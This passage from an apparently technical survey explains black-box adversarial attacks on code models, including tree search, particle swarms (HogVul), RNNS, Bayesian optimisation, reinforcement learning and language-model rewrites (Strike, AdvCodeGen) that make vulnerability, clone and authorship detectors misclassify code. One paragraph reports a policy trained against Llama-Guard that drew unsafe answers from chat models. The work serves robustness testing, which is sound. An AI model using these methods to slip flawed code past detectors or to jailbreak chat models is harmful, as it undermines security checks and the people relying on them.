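Each number in the list (6, 7, 5) selects an option by its remainder when divided by the number of options. With two, three and two options, the remainders are 0, 1 and 1, which give `if (false) { total++; }`. Mutating the 7 to a 9 changes the second remainder to 0 and gives `if (false) { total = 0; }`. Every list of three numbers decodes to a legal fragment, so mutation and crossover can't produce a syntax error, and none of the fragments ever changes a variable. Ferretti and Saletta attacked vulnerability detectors and used the model's confidence as the fitness.

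### Monte Carlo tree search

Quiring and colleagues targeted models that predict who wrote a C or C++ program. They chose sequences of transformations with Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from programs that play board games. Asgari and colleagues list some of the transformations, which change the personal style that an authorship model depends on: replacing `printf` with `cout`, reading from the console instead of a file, adding braces around a single statement and adding an explicit `return` to the main function.

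The search builds a tree in which each branch adds one transformation, and repeats four steps:

1. Start from the original program and follow the most promising branches.
2. Add a transformation that the search has not yet tried at that point.
3. Apply a few more transformations at random and run the target model on the result. This is called a playout.
4. Record the result on every branch along the path.

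A common rule for step 1 picks the branch $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{r}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ is the average fall in the probability of the correct label over the branch's playouts, $n_i$ is the number of visits to that branch, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours branches with few visits, so the search returns to an edit that looked poor at first.

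In the example with two variables, the search might run one playout for each way of completing a first renaming. After `result`, the probability falls by 0.28 with `size` and 0.25 with `end`, an average of 0.265. After `flag`, it falls by 0.18 with `size` and 0.60 with `end`, an average of 0.39. The search therefore favours `flag`, which the greedy search rejected, because it scores a first edit by the average result of the playouts that follow. With 60 possible names for `total`, however, one good choice would raise the average for `flag` by less than 0.01, so the method is better suited to a few style changes than to a long list of names. It also has no information about a branch until it tries it, whereas Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the value of untried edits.

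### Coordinating two kinds of edit

A search over names can reach a local optimum even when rewriting a loop would change the model's prediction. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026; a different group from ALERT's), a method for testing vulnerability detectors, therefore alternates between searching over names and searching over control structures. The two searches share the best program found so far, and when one makes no progress for two rounds, the other takes over from that program.

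The names come from particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate solutions, called particles, towards the best ones found. Each of HogVul's 20 particles is a set of renamings $X$, and it has a velocity $V$ for each variable. In each of up to 20 rounds, the velocity changes as follows:

$$V_{t+1} = \omega V_t + C_1 (G_{\text{local}} - X_t) + C_2 (G_{\text{global}} - X_t)$$

$G_{\text{local}}$ is the best set of names this particle has found, and $G_{\text{global}}$ is the best that any particle has found. Since names are discrete, HogVul converts the velocity into a probability of changing the name, $1 / (1 + e^{-V})$. For example, suppose the old velocity is zero, a mismatch counts as 1, and a variable's name matches the particle's own best but not the swarm's. The chance of a change is then 65% at the start, when $C_2$ is 0.6, and 79% by the last round, when $C_2$ has risen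 to 1.3. Meanwhile, $C_1$ falls from 1.3 to 0.6, so particles explore separately at first and converge later.

To choose structural edits, HogVul counts the program's loops and branches and gives control-flow edits extra weight when it samples a transformation. It also uses masking to find where the model is most sensitive. In one C function, it renamed `copied` to `total_read` and changed `while (1)` to `for (;;)`.

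Across three datasets and three target models, HogVul's success rate averaged 87.5%, compared with 61.1% for ALERT and 62.2% for DIP, which inserts dead code. ALERT can't rewrite loops and DIP can't rename variables, so HogVul's wider choice of edits may explain much of the gap. Yang, He and colleagues compare particle swarms with MHM, greedy search and a genetic algorithm, but only by plotting the searches' paths and measuring how similar the final programs were. The swarm's programs were the most similar, which they take as a sign of good convergence, though it could equally mean that the search settled too early.

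The appendix to *HogVul* (2026) adds stronger baselines on Devign, and HogVul's lead over them is small or absent. Against CodeT5, HogVul reached 97.28%, compared with a reported 96.25% for ITGen, an iterative method. Against GraphCodeBERT, it scored 91.60%, compared with 89.11% for SLODA, which works on whole statements. Against CodeBERT, SLODA scored higher, with 91.52% to HogVul's 87.79%.

HogVul has a clearer advantage over ALERT and DIP in how few queries it needs. Given 30,000 queries on Devign functions, HogVul processed 436 functions and succeeded on 88.18%, while ALERT processed 76 and succeeded on 66.05%, and DIP processed 135 and succeeded on 70.74%. The appendix reports an average of 124 queries per success for HogVul, 600 for ALERT and 463 for DIP. But HogVul used only about 69 queries per function, fewer than four rounds of a 20-particle swarm, so most of its searches must have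 ended long before the particles could converge.

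## How do reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation learn from earlier queries?

MHM proposes every new name at random, so the results of earlier queries don't improve its later proposals. A tester can get more out of the same number of queries by fitting a model to the results so far and using it to predict which edit is most worth trying next.

A tester can learn from earlier queries within one input or across inputs. Within one input, the tester uses the results for some versions of `countAbove` to choose the next version, then discards those results when the search ends. Across inputs, the tester trains a policy on many programs and then applies it to new programs. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring et al., 2019) describes its tree search as a game against the authorship model. This search learns within one input, because it builds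 a new tree for each program.

### RNNS

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, collect variable names from real programs and turn each name into a vector. The encoder that does this is separate from the target model, so their method, RNNS, needs only score-based black-box access. (This group is not the one that developed MHM.) The search goes as follows:

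1. Replace each variable with 16 fixed short names, one at a time, and record the target model's probabilities. Put the variables whose probabilities vary most first.
2. For the first variable, find the 60 names whose vectors lie closest to a point called the seed. The seed starts at the variable's own vector.
3. Run the target model with each of the 60 names. Whenever the probability of the correct label reaches a new low, keep that name. Stop if the prediction changes.
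4. Move the seed in the direction of recent improvement and repeat steps 2 and 3, for up to six rounds. Then go on to the next variable.

Unlike masking, step 1 measures how strongly the model reacts to new names. It also takes 16 times as many queries, or 80 for the five variables in `countAbove`. The six rounds could add another 1,800 queries (5 × 6 × 60).

To move the seed, RNNS compares the vector $E$ of the current best name with that of the previous best:

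$$\Delta = E(\text{current}) - E(\text{previous})$$

$$\bar{\Delta} \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,\bar{\Delta} + \alpha\,\Delta, \qquad \text{seed} = E(\text{current}) + \bar{\Delta}$$

The average $\bar{\Delta}$ starts at zero, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. Suppose `count` is at (0, 0) and the only improvement in the first round comes from `result`, at (1, 0). Then $\Delta$ is (1, 0), $\bar{\Delta}$ is (0.2, 0) and the new seed is (1.2, 0), slightly beyond `result`. If there is no further improvement in the second round, the same $\Delta$ is averaged in again and the seed moves to (1.36, 0). This resembles following a gradient, except that the direction comes from names the tester has already tried.

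The method can stall at the start. If none of the first 60 names for a variable produces a new low, the seed doesn't change, and the published algorithm would try the same 60 names in the next round.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues attacked 18 models, covering three architectures and six tasks. RNNS had the highest success rate against all 18 and used the fewest queries against eight. These are six of the results:

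| Task and target | RNNS | Queries | MHM | Queries | ALERT | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, CodeBERT | 69.2% | 588 | 50.5% | 862 | 52.3% | 1,080 |
| Defects, CodeT5 | 89.5% | 344 | 86.5% | 344 | 76.7% | 721 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 46.5% | 666 | 39.7% | 972 | 28.7% | 2,155 |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 41.3% | 1,122 | 9.6% | 491 | 10.4% | 1,467 |
| Authorship, CodeBERT | 73.4% | 1,030 | 64.7% | 775 | 35.0% | 683 |
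| Problem solved (Java), CodeT5 | 63.8% | 1,049 | 30.6% | 1,108 | 52.0% | 1,189 |

RNNS draws on a larger pool of names than ALERT, which could explain part of its lead. Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested the search itself more fairly by comparing it with particle swarm optimisation on the same pool. Across three tasks with CodeBERT, the swarm's success rate was 6 to 28 points lower than RNNS's, and it used four to seven times as many queries. A third method, based on hashing, used about half as many queries as RNNS but succeeded on only 19% to 32% of programs. The researchers did not compare RNNS with random names from the same pool, so it remains unclear how much the moving seed contributes.

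RNNS accepts a new name only if its vector is close to the original variable's and its length differs by fewer than four characters. Removing both rules raised the success rate against every model, by 2 to 18 percentage points. Even with the rules, RNNS renamed an average of 3.6 variables per success, compared with 5.4 for MHM and 6.0 for ALERT.

RNNS was also tested on models that Yang and colleagues had retrained on ALERT's examples. It succeeded on 12.9% of programs against the retrained clone detector, down from 46.5% against the ordinary one. But its success rate against the defect detector rose from 69.2% to 95.4% after retraining, so training on the examples found by one search can evidently leave a model vulnerable to another.

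The method never accepts a worse program, so, like the greedy search, it would miss the pair `flag` and `end`. It is also poor at targeted tests. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues tried to make the model attribute code to one particular author out of 66, the method succeeded 6.4% of the time.

### Bayesian optimisation

RNNS learns one direction for one variable at a time. Bayesian optimisation learns about combinations. It has three parts:

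- a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried program and how uncertain each prediction is;
- an acquisition rule that uses these predictions to choose the next program;
- an update that corrects the predictions after each query.

The statistical model is usually called a surrogate. It only predicts scores for one search and doesn't classify code, unlike the surrogate models that testers use for transfer.

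ITGen, the method in *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (2025), applies this idea to code. It represents each version of a program as a bit vector and uses the results of failed attempts to predict which version is most promising.

One update on the two-variable example shows the general technique. Each possible renaming gets one bit, in the order `result`, `flag`, `size`, `end`. Greedy search got stuck at the program with `result` and `size`, which is encoded as 1010. The pair that works, `flag` and `end`, is 0101. With 60 candidates for each of five variables, `countAbove` would need 300 bits.

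Suppose the statistical model initially expects every program to lower the probability of the correct label by $\mu = 0.30$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.20$. It also assumes that similar programs have similar scores, so that the correlation between two programs is $0.8^h$, where $h$ is the number of bits in which they differ. The tester now measures 1010 and finds a fall of $y = 0.28$. The predictions for every other program become

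$$\mu'(x) = \mu + 0.8^h (y - \mu), \qquad \sigma'(x) = \sigma\sqrt{1 - 0.8^{2h}}$$

A simple acquisition rule adds each program's predicted score to the uncertainty of that prediction and picks the program with the highest total. This favours programs whose predicted score is high or very uncertain.

| Program | Bits that differ from 1010 | Expected fall | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
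| `result` alone | 1 | 0.284 | 0.120 | 0.404 |
| `result` and `end` | 2 | 0.287 | 0.154 | 0.441 |
| `flag` alone | 3 | 0.290 | 0.172 | 0.462 |
| `flag` and `end` | 4 | 0.292 | 0.182 | 0.474 |

The rule picks `flag` and `end`, which lowers the probability by 0.60 and changes the prediction. This was partly luck. The measured fall was slightly smaller than the model's starting estimate, so programs far from the one just tried got higher totals, and the best program happened to be the farthest away. If the starting estimate had been zero, the measured fall of 0.28 would have exceeded it. The rule would then have chosen `result` alone or `size` alone, each with a total of 0.344, and ranked `flag` with `end` last at 0.297. The starting estimate matters less after more queries.

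A bit vector makes every pair of names equally different, so trying `sum` tells us nothing about `total`, even if the target model treats the two names almost identically. RNNS's vectors capture such similarities, but its search doesn't estimate uncertainty. A method could combine uncertainty estimates with these similarities by using name vectors instead of bits to compare programs.

ITGen's evaluation covered nine models and included both code understanding and code generation tasks. On average, its success rate was 48% higher than ALERT's and 70% higher than BeamAttack's. These are relative gains, so a 48% gain over a method that succeeds on 40% of programs would mean succeeding on 59%. The larger gain over BeamAttack suggests that BeamAttack did worse than ALERT in these experiments, whereas Du and colleagues found BeamAttack better in all 18 of theirs.

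### Editing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, by rewarding it for good results. To use it on code, a researcher describes the search as a Markov decision process. The state is the current program. An action is a transformation and a site, such as renaming `count` to `flag`. The reward is the fall in the probability of the correct label:

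$$r_t = p(y \mid x_t) - p(y \mid x_{t+1})$$

An episode is a series of edits that starts with the original program and ends at a success or a step limit. The rewards in an episode add up to the total fall from the first program to the last, because the intermediate values cancel. A policy that maximises the total will therefore make a weak first edit if it leads to a better final program.

Q-learning does this by estimating a value $Q(s, a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. The value is the total reward the tester can expect after taking that action and then choosing well. After each step, which leads to a new state $s'$, the estimate changes by

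$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \eta \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a) \right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. We can run two episodes on the earlier example with $\eta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and every value starting at zero. One episode renames `count` to `result` and then `total` to `size`. The other renames `count` to `flag` and then `total` to `end`.

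| | `result`, then `size` | `flag`, then `end` |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for first edit | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Reward for second edit | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Value of first edit after one episode | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| Value of second edit after one episode | 0.040 | 0.275 |
| Value of first edit after repeating the episode | 0.170 | 0.175 |

After one episode, `flag` looks much worse than `result`, because its value reflects only its own small reward. When the learner repeats the episode, the value of `end` feeds back into it:

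$$0.025 + 0.5 \times (0.05 + 0.275 - 0.025) = 0.175$$

Now `flag` is slightly ahead. With more repetitions, its value approaches 0.60, and the value of `result`, followed by `size`, approaches 0.28. The learner has to try `flag` again while it still looks like the worse choice, so Q-learning normally takes some actions at random.

For one small program, this is a slow way to find what four queries had already revealed. For a larger program, a table of values would be impossible to fill, since `countAbove` alone has 845 million states. Researchers therefore often train a neural network to estimate the values from a description of the program. What the network learns about the loop counter in one function can then guide the choice of edit in another.

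*Generating Adversarial Examples of Source Code Classification Models* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used Q-learning to find such examples. According to Asgari and colleagues, the target model was ASTNN, which classified programs by what they do, and the reward was the drop in its confidence. Tian and Wang's group is separate from the one that developed CODA.

Other methods skip the values and train the policy directly. If a policy $A_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ turns a program $x$ into $x'$ and earns a reward $r$, a policy-gradient method changes the weights in the direction

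$$r \, \nabla_\theta \log A_\theta(x' \mid x)$$

Policy-gradient methods update the policy that chooses edits, so that edits with high rewards become more likely. They need only black-box access to the target model because they compute the gradient for the policy alone. CARL, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024, uses a policy gradient to attack models that summarise, translate and repair code.

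### Large action sets and rare rewards

A policy for `countAbove` must choose among 300 renamings at the first step, not counting dead code or structural changes. It can try only a small share of them often enough to learn what they do. One remedy is to have the policy first pick one of five variables and then one of 60 names, so that it scores 65 options instead of 300.

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018) uses this approach for models that take networks as input. Each edit adds or deletes a link between two nodes, and a network with 1,000 nodes has about a million ordered pairs of nodes to score. Choosing the two nodes one after the other reduces this to 2,000 scores. The reward is zero until the last edit. The paper uses Q-learning because it was more stable in early experiments than an actor-critic method, a kind of policy gradient.

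Learning is slow when the reward comes only at the end of an episode, because a failed episode doesn't show which edits were useful. A tester who can see only the predicted label has the same problem. If the reward is 1 for a changed prediction and 0 otherwise, a new policy may run for hundreds of episodes before it receives its first reward. Rewarding each fall in the original label's probability gives the policy feedback after every query, but this requires access to the model's scores.

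### Four strategies against clone detectors

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) ran a large trial of reinforcement learning on code in *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations*. Their tool, CloneGen, has 15 transformations, including renaming variables, converting loops, adding junk code and replacing constants with arithmetic. They encoded the possible edits to a program as a bit vector. The vector for a short C program that breaks a sum into banknotes had 45 bits, which gives $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion, possible versions of the program.

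Four strategies chose the edits:

- Random search set each bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- A genetic algorithm looked for the version whose text differed most from the original.
- A Markov chain Monte Carlo method looked for code that a simple language model found surprising.
- A reinforcement-learning policy chose one of the 15 transformations at a time. Zhang, Guo and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method.

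The first three methods used no feedback from the model, but the policy's reward depended on the classifications of TextLSTM, one of the three clone detectors in the evaluation. Asgari and colleagues write that none of the methods used such feedback, which is incorrect for the policy. TextLSTM processes programs as text. The policy got no feedback from the other two detectors, ASTNN and TBCCD, which use syntax trees, so for those two the experiment measured transfer from TextLSTM.

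The policy received 10 points, and the episode ended, if TextLSTM no longer classified the new program as a clone of the original. Otherwise it lost 0.5 points times the similarity between the program before and after the edit. This penalty gave the policy feedback at every step and pushed it towards larger changes. Inserting junk code added a further penalty of zero for the first insertion, half a point for the second, one point for the third, and so on. A third insertion that left the text 90% similar would score −0.45 − 1 = −1.45.

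Zhang, Guo and colleagues applied each strategy to 52,000 C programs, with 500 solutions to each of 104 problems. The detectors then had to distinguish a program paired with its transformed version from two programs that solve different problems. The table shows the detectors' F1 scores, where a lower score means a more effective attack, and the time each strategy took to produce its programs.

| Strategy | TextLSTM | ASTNN | TBCCD | Hours |
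|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.990 | |
| Random search | 0.882 | 0.701 | 0.891 | 0.88 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.666 | 0.592 | 0.739 | 4.33 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.877 | 0.676 | 0.908 | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.502 | 0.530 | 0.863 | 168 |

The policy did best against TextLSTM, the detector that supplied its reward. Its lead over the genetic algorithm shrank from 0.164 on TextLSTM to 0.062 on ASTNN, and on TBCCD the genetic algorithm was far ahead. There, 32.9% of the genetic algorithm's clones escaped detection, compared with 12.9% of the policy's. (Scores are comparable within a column but perhaps not between columns. TBCCD's F1 scores follow from its published precision and recall in the usual way, while those for the other two detectors don't, which suggests a different kind of average.)

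The experiment also gave only the policy access to a detector's output. A genetic algorithm that used TextLSTM's output as its fitness might have matched the policy, so the results show the value of feedback more clearly than the value of reinforcement learning. The same study also got a similar result without any search. Inserting junk code, replacing constants, and deleting comments and debugging output wherever possible lowered TBCCD's F1 score to 0.860, about as far as the policy did in a week of computing.

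The policy's programs were the hardest to learn from. Zhang, Guo and colleagues retrained the detectors on the original programs plus new examples from all four strategies. Each detector then scored lowest on the policy's programs (0.941 for TextLSTM, 0.867 for ASTNN and 0.872 for TBCCD). The gap was largest for TBCCD, which scored at least 0.949 on programs from the other strategies. The policy's extra computing time may be worthwhile for a developer who wants examples that still expose weaknesses after retraining.

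### When does training a policy pay?

A trained policy can need very few queries for each new input. The clearest recent evidence comes from ordinary text. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose replacement words, rewarding it for lowering the target model's confidence and for staying close to the original meaning. The policy is a version of BERT with 109.5 million parameters, of which training changes about 0.6 million. To attack a new text, the method masks words to rank their importance, then greedily tries the policy's best suggestions for the most important ones. This resembles the heuristic searches for code, but with candidates from a trained policy.

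In one set of experiments, the attack targeted BERT classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it reduced their accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries per example. This result doesn't carry over directly to code. One successful edit replaced a full stop with the letter "g", and edits like that would often cause syntax errors in a program. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also leave training queries out of their count, because they train against models that run offline and take little compute.

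For a tester who pays for every query, those training queries matter. Suppose training takes $T$ queries and the policy then saves an average of $s$ queries on each input compared with an ordinary search. Training pays for itself once the number of inputs $n$ satisfies

$$n \ge \frac{T}{s}$$

If a search takes 300 queries per program and a trained policy takes 20, the policy saves 280 queries per program. If training took 50,000 queries, the policy makes up for them after 50,000 / 280, or about 179 programs. CodeBERT correctly classifies about 1,740 of the 2,732 functions in the Devign test set, so a tester who attacks all 1,740 would reach that point after roughly a tenth of them.

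Real training budgets can be larger. *REPLICANT* (2026), which trains policies to evade malware detectors, uses 25,000 episodes, in 50 updates of 500. At each step, its agent chooses whether to query the detector or make another change, and it must query at least once every ten steps. If each episode used ten queries, training would take 250,000 queries. At the same saving of 280 queries per program, the policy would have to be used on 893 programs to save more queries than its training took.

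The saving should include failed searches, which usually take the most queries or time. The comparison is fair only if both methods succeed about equally often, because a policy can also use fewer queries by giving up early. The saving can also be negative. CloneGen's policy took an average of 11.6 seconds per program and its genetic algorithm took 0.3 seconds, so training the policy would not save running time, however many programs it was used on.

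The calculation also assumes that the target stays the same. A developer who retrains a model every week and tests 100 functions each time would never reach 179 functions on one version, so the policy would have to keep working on the next. The evidence on this is mixed. CloneGen's policy lost most of its advantage on TBCCD. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had more success training a policy against Llama-Guard-4-12B, a low-cost model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, and then using it to attack chat models. The trained policy produced more unsafe answers than an untrained copy in all six settings, and in four it beat PAIR, a method that uses a language model to rephrase prompts. Much of what it learned from the classifier therefore still worked on the chat models, so a tester could send most training queries to a model other than the target.

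## What changes when a language model proposes the edits?

CloneGen's policy chose among 15 fixed transformations, and RNNS took replacement variable names from a fixed pool. The researcher sets the possible edits in advance, and the search can only combine them. A large language model can write new edits for the program under test. ALERT and CodeAttack used CodeBERT to suggest replacements, but CodeBERT fills in a few hidden tokens at a time, while a large language model can rewrite a whole loop.

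The usual design has three parts. The language model proposes rewrites, and a checker, such as a parser or a set of tests, discards the invalid ones. A search procedure then runs the target model on the remaining rewrites and uses its output to decide which to keep. The search is necessary because the language model alone cannot determine how a rewrite will affect the target's output.

### Strike

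Duan and colleagues built a method of this kind called Strike, which had the highest success rate in all nine of their combinations of task and target model. It works as follows, and stops as soon as a test succeeds:

1. A parser splits the function into small blocks. Some contain declarations and simple statements, and others are control structures such as `if` statements and loops. Where blocks are nested, Strike keeps only the innermost.
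2. For each block, Strike asks the language model for ten versions with one to four lines of dead code. The prompt asks for lines that look like a developer's temporary checks and only read existing variables.
3. Strike drops duplicates and versions that don't parse. It ranks the rest by how close their embeddings are to the original block's and keeps the top five.
4. An adaptive exploration combines these versions across blocks, using the target model's score.
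5. Starting from the best program so far, Strike repeats steps 2 to 4 for control structures, asking for equivalent forms of each one. It then does the same for the order of independent statements.
6. A greedy search renames identifiers, without using the language model.

After the structural steps, `countAbove` might look like this:

```java
int countAbove(int[] values, int limit) {
    int total = values.length;
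    int count = 0;
    int remaining = total - count;
    for (int i = 0; i < total; i++) {
        if (!(values[i] <= limit)) {
            count++;
        }
    }
    return count;
}
```

The language model added `remaining`, rewrote the comparison and swapped the first two declarations. Strike would reject a version that moved `remaining` above either of those declarations, because `remaining` depends on both.

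In step 4, Strike begins exploring with a batch of three candidate programs. If the best one lowers the score, it becomes the new starting point, and the next three candidates each add an untried rewrite to it. Otherwise Strike tries a new batch from the old starting point. After two failed batches in a row, it reduces the batch size by one, and it stops after two failed batches of size one. A stage that never lowers the score ends after at most 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 queries.

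Renaming can take far more queries. Strike samples 256 programs from public data, keeps the 32 least similar to the program under test and pools their identifiers. For each identifier in the program, the candidate replacements are the 30 names in this pool that most resemble it. In every round, Strike tries every candidate for each identifier it has not yet renamed, then makes the best change. The rewritten `countAbove` has six variables, including `remaining`, so renaming them could take up to 180 + 150 + 120 + 90 + 60 + 30 = 630 queries. Strike makes the best change even if it raises the score, and stops after two such changes in a row. But it never renames the same identifier twice, so in the earlier example it would choose `result`, then `size`, and miss the pair `flag` and `end`.

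Duan and colleagues removed parts of Strike in turn. The table shows average success rates over clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarisation.

| Version | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.0% | 65.9% | 64.7% |
| No dead code | 67.0% | 61.4% | 58.2% |
| No control-structure rewrites | 69.8% | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| No reordering | 71.4% | 60.6% | 57.3% |
| Renaming only | 63.0% | 53.2% | 48.4% |
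| Structural rewrites only | 28.9% | 29.3% | 37.5% |

Renaming, the only stage that doesn't use the language model, contributes the most. Removing it lowers success by 27 to 48 points, compared with 13 to 16 points for removing all of the language model's rewrites.

The choice of language model also made less difference than one might expect. The main experiments used OpenChat-3.5, an open model, and Duan and colleagues repeated them with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano:

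| Target and task | OpenChat-3.5 | Queries | GPT-5-nano | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clones | 42.0% | 906 | 41.2% | 918 |
| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | 98.9% | 1,505 | 98.7% | 1,465 |
| CodeBERT, summaries | 90.0% | 155 | 89.0% | 152 |
| CodeGPT, clones | 32.5% | 932 | 34.7% | 816 |
| CodeGPT, vulnerabilities | 98.8% | 1,409 | 91.5% | 332 |
| CodeGPT, summaries | 66.3% | 241 | 71.0% | 273 |

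Both proposers are weak by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show what a much stronger one could do.

### Checking Strike's programs

Strike counts a success only if the final program passes a set of static checks, which examine the code without running it. For dead code, the original statements must be intact, and the new lines must not call functions or assign to existing variables. For renaming, every occurrence of a name must change, and no two names may clash. Pass rates were 99.6% for renaming, 98.7% for dead code, 97.9% for reordering and 92.6% for control structures. The checks were inconclusive for most of the control-structure rewrites that did not pass.

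For vulnerability detection, Duan and colleagues also put each transformed function back into its source file, compiled and ran the program, and compared its behaviour with the original's. A flawed program had to fail in the same way as the original, and a safe one had to print the same output. About 88% of the programs could be tested like this, and at least 98.4% of those passed. Counting only programs that passed lowered Strike's success rate against CodeBERT from 98.8% to 97.6%, so broken programs explain very little of its success on this task.

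There is some doubt about which programs these were. The paper names the dataset as Juliet, a suite of C programs with labelled flaws. But the number of functions, the test set size and CodeBERT's accuracy are identical to those for Devign, whose functions come from large projects and would be hard to run in isolation.

### AdvCodeGen

*AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model with almost no search. It has 19 rules for rewriting C and C++ code. Six change control statements, four add nesting, four change names and types, and five change operators. A parser finds the rules that apply to a piece of code, and AdvCodeGen picks one at random. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the code, the parser checks the syntax, and the target model classifies the result. If the target model still finds the flaw, AdvCodeGen applies another rule, for up to four steps. The method needs only the target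 model's labels because it never compares scores.

Jung and colleagues started from vulnerable functions and counted a success when the detector labelled the new version safe. These are the results on BigVul, a set of functions linked to publicly reported flaws. The "plain prompt" column is for a language model that was given no rules for rewriting the code and was not told to mislead a detector.

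| Target | AdvCodeGen | Plain prompt | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 72.3% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| CodeBERT | 67.8% | 48.4% | 2.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 14.4% | 13.1% | 52.1% |
| UniXcoder | 72.1% | 49.3% | 2.8% |
| StarCoder2 | 81.5% | 55.6% | 0.7% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 65.9% | 49.7% | 1.3% |

On Devign, the highest rate was 60.3%, against CodeGen2.5. Telling the language model to evade detectors, still without rules, worked slightly less well than the plain prompt, averaging 30.2% over both datasets compared with 33.9%. GraphCodeBERT is the exception in the table. Jung and colleagues suggest that its use of data flow protects it from structural changes but makes it depend more on names, which ALERT changes.

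Some of the single-rule results are suspiciously high. Adding redundant brackets, so that `x + y * z` becomes `(x + (y * z))`, changed 54% of CodeT5's predictions on BigVul, while ALERT's whole search over names changed 2.8%. A language model may also alter a function's layout or drop its comments when copying it out, and those edits may have changed the predictions. Asking GPT-4o-mini to return each function unchanged would have tested this, but the experiment had no such control.

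Jung and colleagues checked the BigVul programs only for syntax. To estimate how often the rewrites break code, they applied them to 160 C++ problems with unit tests. All 160 programs still passed their tests after one rewrite, but only 149 did after four. At least one rule is unsafe as printed. It inserts an empty `case 0` above `case 1` in a `switch` statement. C continues from an empty case into the next one, so the new program runs the code for `case 1` when the value is 0.

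### GPT-4 writes and LeetCode checks

Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, checked edits much more strictly, by submitting every rewritten program to LeetCode, a site that tests answers to programming problems. They trained seven language models and an older network based on code2vec to recognise which of 198 programmers wrote a LeetCode solution. They took 4,072 solutions that at least one of the language models attributed correctly and had GPT-4 rewrite each one 28 times, using a different prompt each time, which produced 114,016 programs. The prompts asked for changes such as replacing "for" loops with "while" loops or using a new naming style.

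The site accepted only 47,716 of the variants, or 42%. A parser then checked that the requested change applied to the program and that GPT-4 had made that change and no other. Human reviewers had noticed that GPT-4 tended to delete comments while making other edits, and the researchers excluded those cases. After all checks, 35,498 variants remained, 31% of the total.

These variants misled Code Llama 56.6% of the time, DeepSeek-Coder 28.7% and CodeBERT 17.8%, compared with 42.2% for the older network. The researchers had trained only a small part of Code Llama, which may explain its high rate. These rates are shares of variants, each made with one kind of edit and no search, so they can't be compared with the share of programs that a search eventually breaks. Edits that changed more lines generally succeeded more often.

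### Wider edits or better search?

A new method can succeed more often because it has more kinds of edit or because it chooses among them better. An experiment can separate these two causes only if it changes either the set of edits or the way of choosing them and keeps the other fixed.

Strike's ablations, which vary the edits, show that adding structural rewrites to renaming helps. But removing a stage also removes its queries, so some of the loss may come from having fewer tries. No version chooses its rewrites at random or takes them from fixed rules, so the ablations can't show how much the exploration or the language model contributes. A comparison with ALERT, which only renames variables, suggests that more than half of Strike's lead over ALERT needs no language model. Against CodeGPT, ALERT averaged 38.3% over the three tasks, Strike's renaming stage alone averaged 53.2%, and the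 full method averaged 65.9%. Strike can also rename functions, which may account for part of the renaming stage's lead over ALERT.

Dipongkor and colleagues compared GPT-4 with ALERT on renaming alone, which kept the kind of edit roughly the same. ALERT succeeded 72% of the time on average and GPT-4 21%. ALERT tries many names and uses the target's scores to choose among them, while GPT-4 wrote each renaming without any feedback. The gap shows how much repeated tries with feedback help, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's names are worse. GPT-4 works with any target, whereas ALERT needs a related model that can fill in hidden tokens, so the researchers could not use ALERT on DeepSeek-Coder or Code Llama.

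Jung and colleagues came close to isolating the language model's contribution by writing a second version of their 19 rules as ordinary code, with no language model. But they compared only how varied the two versions' programs were, not how often those programs misled a detector.

Chen and Besenk (2026) used a cleaner design in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, which tested text classifiers on film reviews, news and GitHub issues. They chose a word to edit either by masking words to find an influential one or by picking at random. They then either had a language model weaken or remove the word, or deleted it themselves. The table shows the share of variants that changed the prediction and passed automatic checks of meaning and fluency, averaged over three datasets and four models.

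| Edit | Word chosen by masking | Word chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Language model rewrites | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Fixed rule deletes | 1.7% | 1.3% |

Here, how the edit was written mattered much more than the choice of word. But masking is weak guidance, since it doesn't use the results of earlier edits. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) kept the proposing model and the number of attempts fixed but removed feedback or strategy guidance from the search, and the resulting rules did no better than renaming alone. For code models, the equivalent test would run Strike with rewrites from either a language model or fixed rules, chosen either by score or at random, with the same number of queries each time.

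### The cost of proposals

Calls to the language model that writes the edits don't appear in the usual query count, even though one call can cost much more than one query. If a method makes $Q$ queries and $P$ proposal calls, and a call costs as much as $c$ queries, the total cost in queries is

$$C = Q + cP$$

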